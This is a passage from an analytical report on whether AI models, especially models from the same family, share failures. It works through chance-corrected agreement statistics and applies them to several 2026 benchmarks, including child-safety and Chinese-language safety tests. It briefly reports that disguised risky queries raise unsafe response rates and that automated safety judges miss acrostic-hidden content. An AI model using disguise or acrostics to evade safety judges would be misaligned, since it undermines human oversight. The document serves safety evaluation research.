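The same model labelled the failures of both families, so if it over-used certain labels, that would raise every correlation in the table and couldn't easily explain the gap. Still, the study covers only two families and ranks kinds of error by their share of the failures rather than by failure rate, so hazards may not behave the same way.

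In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) looked for resemblance between models in harmless choices, such as naming a tree, a tool or a painter. The study covered 105 models and 96 prompts, with up to eight answers to each prompt. Most models gave the same answers (95% of the trees were oaks), so Parikh looked for pairs of models that shared unusual ones.

A first test flagged 259 of the 5,460 pairs of models. But two unrelated models that both avoid the common answer will sometimes agree on a rare one, just as two models that fail often will share failures. After Parikh adjusted for how often each model avoided the common answer and how unusual its alternatives tended to be, no pair stood out.

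The test could have missed a real resemblance, because a single pair of models shares too few rare answers in 96 categories for it to detect much. When Parikh pooled the pairs by family, relatives shared more answers than their individual tendencies could explain. For 56 of the 93 models with relatives in the study, the most similar model was a relative, compared with about 43 expected from the tendencies alone. Evaluators of hazards face the same shortage of data when failures are rare, so they should pool pairs by family before concluding that relatives fail independently.

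Similarity within model families had little effect on the study's main result, a ranking of models by how conventional their answers were. Parikh rescored each model after removing the other models in its family from the comparison group, and the new ranking correlated at 0.993 with the old one. The largest change was in the GPT family, which had 16 models. GPT-5.6 Sol moved from 25th to 17th most unconventional.

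Models built from the same base model can also behave differently. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 share a base model, but their most frequent answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories, apparently because of later training.

Similarities within a model family can also distort difficulty estimates, because the family's shared failures can make a question look hard even if it is easy for other models. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, checked 35,550 questions for this distortion, using the results of 30 models from 2024. Their method scores each question's difficulty from the models that fail it, giving more weight to failures by models that seldom fail. They called a question family-dominated if one family supplied more than 90% of its score and at least two members of that family had failed it. Only 246 questions (0.69%) were family-dominated, and none of them was among the thousand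 hardest.

The figure is reassuring about the difficulty scores, but it is weaker evidence about shared weaknesses than it seems. If every Qwen model and one strong model from another family fail a question, it usually won't count as dominated by Qwen, because the strong model's failure adds so much to the score. Qwen dominated 232 of the 246 questions, but it also supplied a third of the models and so had the most chances to produce two failures on the same question. The test can find weaknesses that are nearly exclusive to one family, but not those that are only more common in it.

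### Failures shared by chance

If two models each fail on 90% of prompts, both will fail on 81% of prompts even if their failures are unrelated. A popular measure of overlap divides the number of prompts that both models fail by the number that at least one fails. It gives 0.81 / 0.99, or 82%, for these two models, but under 3% for two unrelated models that each fail on 5% of prompts. Raw overlap therefore has the same fault as raw failure rates, since it rises with the models' overall tendency to fail.

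Chance-corrected agreement removes much of this effect. If the models' failure rates are p₁ and p₂ and their failures are independent, the share of prompts on which they agree, by both failing or both passing, should be

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Cohen's kappa compares this with the agreement observed:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

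The correction changes the findings of Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*. They wrote 1,145 everyday questions in which the plan can't work, and hid the problem among prices, distances and times. The title refers to a person who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. The 12 models tested failed on between 45.2% and 91.2% of the questions.

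Wu and colleagues published the overlap for the five most similar and five least similar pairs of models. They concluded that the weaker models tend to share the same failures and that Claude Opus 4.7's failures are the most distinctive. The kappa values calculated here from their failure rates show a different pattern.

| Pair | Failure rates | Both fail, expected by chance | Both fail, observed | Overlap | Kappa |
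|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.6%, 87.9% | 75.2% | 79.8% | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M2.7 | 87.9%, 91.2% | 80.2% | 82.2% | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.7 | 85.6%, 91.2% | 78.1% | 79.0% | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 45.2%, 82.0% | 37.1% | 41.7% | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and MiniMax-M2.7 | 45.2%, 91.2% | 41.2% | 43.7% | 0.47 | 0.09 |

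DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax have one of the five highest overlaps, but they share barely more failures than chance would produce. The two DeepSeek V4 models have the highest kappa of the ten published pairs. Correcting for chance therefore removes much of the apparent similarity among weak models but leaves the similarity within the DeepSeek family.

MiniMax also failed on 97% of the questions that Claude failed, so Claude's failures are rarely specific to Claude. The overlap is low because Claude failed on half as many questions as MiniMax, which limits the overlap for this pair to 0.50.

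Kappa also has a ceiling when two models' failure rates are far apart. The ceiling is about 0.15 for Claude and MiniMax, so kappa is best for comparing pairs with similar failure rates. The odds ratio, which has no such ceiling, compares a model's odds of failing where the other model failed with its odds of failing where the other passed. It is about 11 for the two DeepSeek models, 4.5 for Claude and MiniMax, and 2.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax.

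All 12 models failed on 207 of the questions. If the models had failed independently, their failure rates would imply only 16 such questions, so many of the 207 are hard for every model. Some of the excess comes from how Wu and colleagues built the test. They kept questions that a model from a pool of four had failed, and all four were among the 12 tested later. They also kept up to five versions of each scenario. The count of 207 therefore can't show how often all the models would fail an ordinary question.

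Wu and colleagues also claim that their four kinds of trap have a consistent order of difficulty. They rank "missing prerequisite", where a tool lacks a property the plan requires (for example, using a slotted spoon to carry water), as the hardest. It does have the highest average failure rate, but it is the easiest of the four for GPT-5.5. "Environmental mismatch", where the setting makes the plan fail (for example, using a lighter underwater), is the only kind among the two hardest for all 12 models.

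The 12 models come from eight developers. If each developer is counted once, a given kind of trap would rank among the two hardest of four for all eight by chance 0.4% of the time, and at least one of the four kinds would do so about 1.6% of the time. This is decent evidence that the models share the high rank, although the gap to the third-hardest kind is only 1.3 percentage points for MiniMax-M2.7 and 2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

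### Results for hazards

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a child-safety benchmark, shows how much the three claims can differ. It tested seven models on 500 prompts in twelve risk categories. Some prompts are written as if by a child growing dependent on a chatbot, and others as if by someone seeking help to deceive or exploit a child. The models' overall failure rates ranged from 2.3% to 58.0%.

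Every model failed on the same three prompts in at least two of three runs. If the models failed independently at these rates, we would expect about 0.004 such prompts, so chance doesn't explain the overlap. There could have been at most about a dozen, because Claude Fable 5 failed on only about that many prompts. The three prompts belong to three different categories, so they aren't evidence that any one hazard is hard for every model.

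The categories with the most failures vary from model to model.

| Model | Overall failure rate | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.3% | Standing in for a therapist (26%), emotional dependency (17%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.0% | Technical requests with a respectable-sounding purpose |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | Treating the AI as a person (56%), online grooming (47%), emotional dependency (44%) |
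| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33.1% | Emotional relationships with AI, mental illness |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.0% | Grooming, fraud, impersonation and similar requests from would-be abusers |

Emotional dependency is near the top of the failure rankings for Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Grok. Opus 4.6 handles that kind of conversation well, so the weakness isn't shared by all models, or even by all of Anthropic's. OpenAI's two models also have different failure profiles. But Fable 5's percentages come from very few failures, so its ranking could easily change with new prompts.

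*SHARP* found more agreement between models. Its three judges scored every response from 11 models for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. Unreliable information had the highest average score in every model and ethical problems had the lowest, even though the models' average risk scores differed by a factor of more than 13. Among the worst 5% of responses for each kind of harm, the order varied more between models, and bias was more severe than unreliable information in several of them.

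The agreement on averages may reflect how the judges score. The four scores come from different questions to the judges, who may give higher marks on one question than on another. That would put the same kind of harm first in every model, whatever the models did.

In the Chinese-language benchmark *Who Judges the Judges?*, disguised risky queries have both a higher rank than plain ones and a high failure rate in all four models tested. The models came from different developers and received 538 risky queries and 8,877 disguised versions of them. They gave unsafe responses to between 0.93% and 3.35% of the plain queries and between 11.68% and 30.05% of the disguised ones. The lowest rate for disguised queries is above the highest rate for plain ones, so disguise made all four models less safe.

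The benchmark's risk categories are harder to interpret. The order of the four models changes from one category to another, but the models may still have the same weak categories. If one model fails on 30% of category X and 10% of category Y, and another fails on 20% and 15%, their order reverses between the categories even though X is harder for both.

### Causes of a shared high rank

A hazard may rank high in every model because of the test, developers' choices, or something in the models' training. The ranks look the same in all three cases.

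The test itself is the easiest explanation to check. In the car-wash study, the two kinds of trap with the highest average failure rates averaged 6.9 and 6.6 distracting numbers per question, compared with 5.4 and 5.9 for the other two. Within every kind, models failed more often on questions with more of these numbers, so the numbers may explain part of the difference between kinds. Evaluators could rewrite the questions to have equal counts and see whether the kinds still rank in the same order.

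A hazard can also rank similarly across models because of the judge's errors. *Who Judges the Judges?* tested seven automated judges, and all of them missed more unsafe responses when the query involved an acrostic, in which the first characters of the lines spell out a message. Any of these judges would make acrostics look safer than they are, whichever model was being tested.

A judge may also favour related models. In *CAREBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 supplies 70% of the weight in the final score, and the two models with the lowest failure rates are both Claude models. This may well be a coincidence. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues chose the weights to match human judgements, and GPT-5.4, which supplies 25% of the weight, had the highest failure rate. Scoring the same responses with judges from other developers would help to settle whether the judge's preference affected the results.

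Developers' policies are a second possible cause. In *CAREBench*, GPT-5.4 often declined a harmful request and then offered a supposedly safer alternative, which the judges counted as a failure if it was still useful to an abuser. Its developer may have intended it to offer alternatives. If several developers adopted that policy, the same categories could rank high in all their models even if each model behaved as its developer intended. Comparing the failed responses with the developers' published rules would show how many failures followed from policy.

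The best evidence about the effect of training comes from models whose developers release copies from several stages of it. Parikh gave the one-word prompts to each stage of the open model OLMo 3.1 32B. Before fine-tuning, 23% of its answers matched the most common answer among the 105 models. After fine-tuning on example responses, 54% did, and later stages changed that share little.

Before fine-tuning, the model already gave the most common answer a higher probability than the field's other leading answers in 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. Fine-tuning made the model more likely to give that answer. Evaluators could run hazard prompts on the same copies of the model, saved at different stages of training, to see when a hazard reaches the top of the ranking, but the developers of most leading models don't release copies from the earlier stages.

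When the stages aren't available, evaluators can change the prompt and test the same model again. Wu and colleagues took the car-wash responses in which four models had noticed the problem but gone along with the plan anyway, and asked the models about the underlying fact without the story. Each model corrected more than 90% of these failures, so the models evidently had the knowledge they needed. The researchers did not repeat this for the responses in which a model never noticed the problem, and some of those failures may have been due to ignorance.
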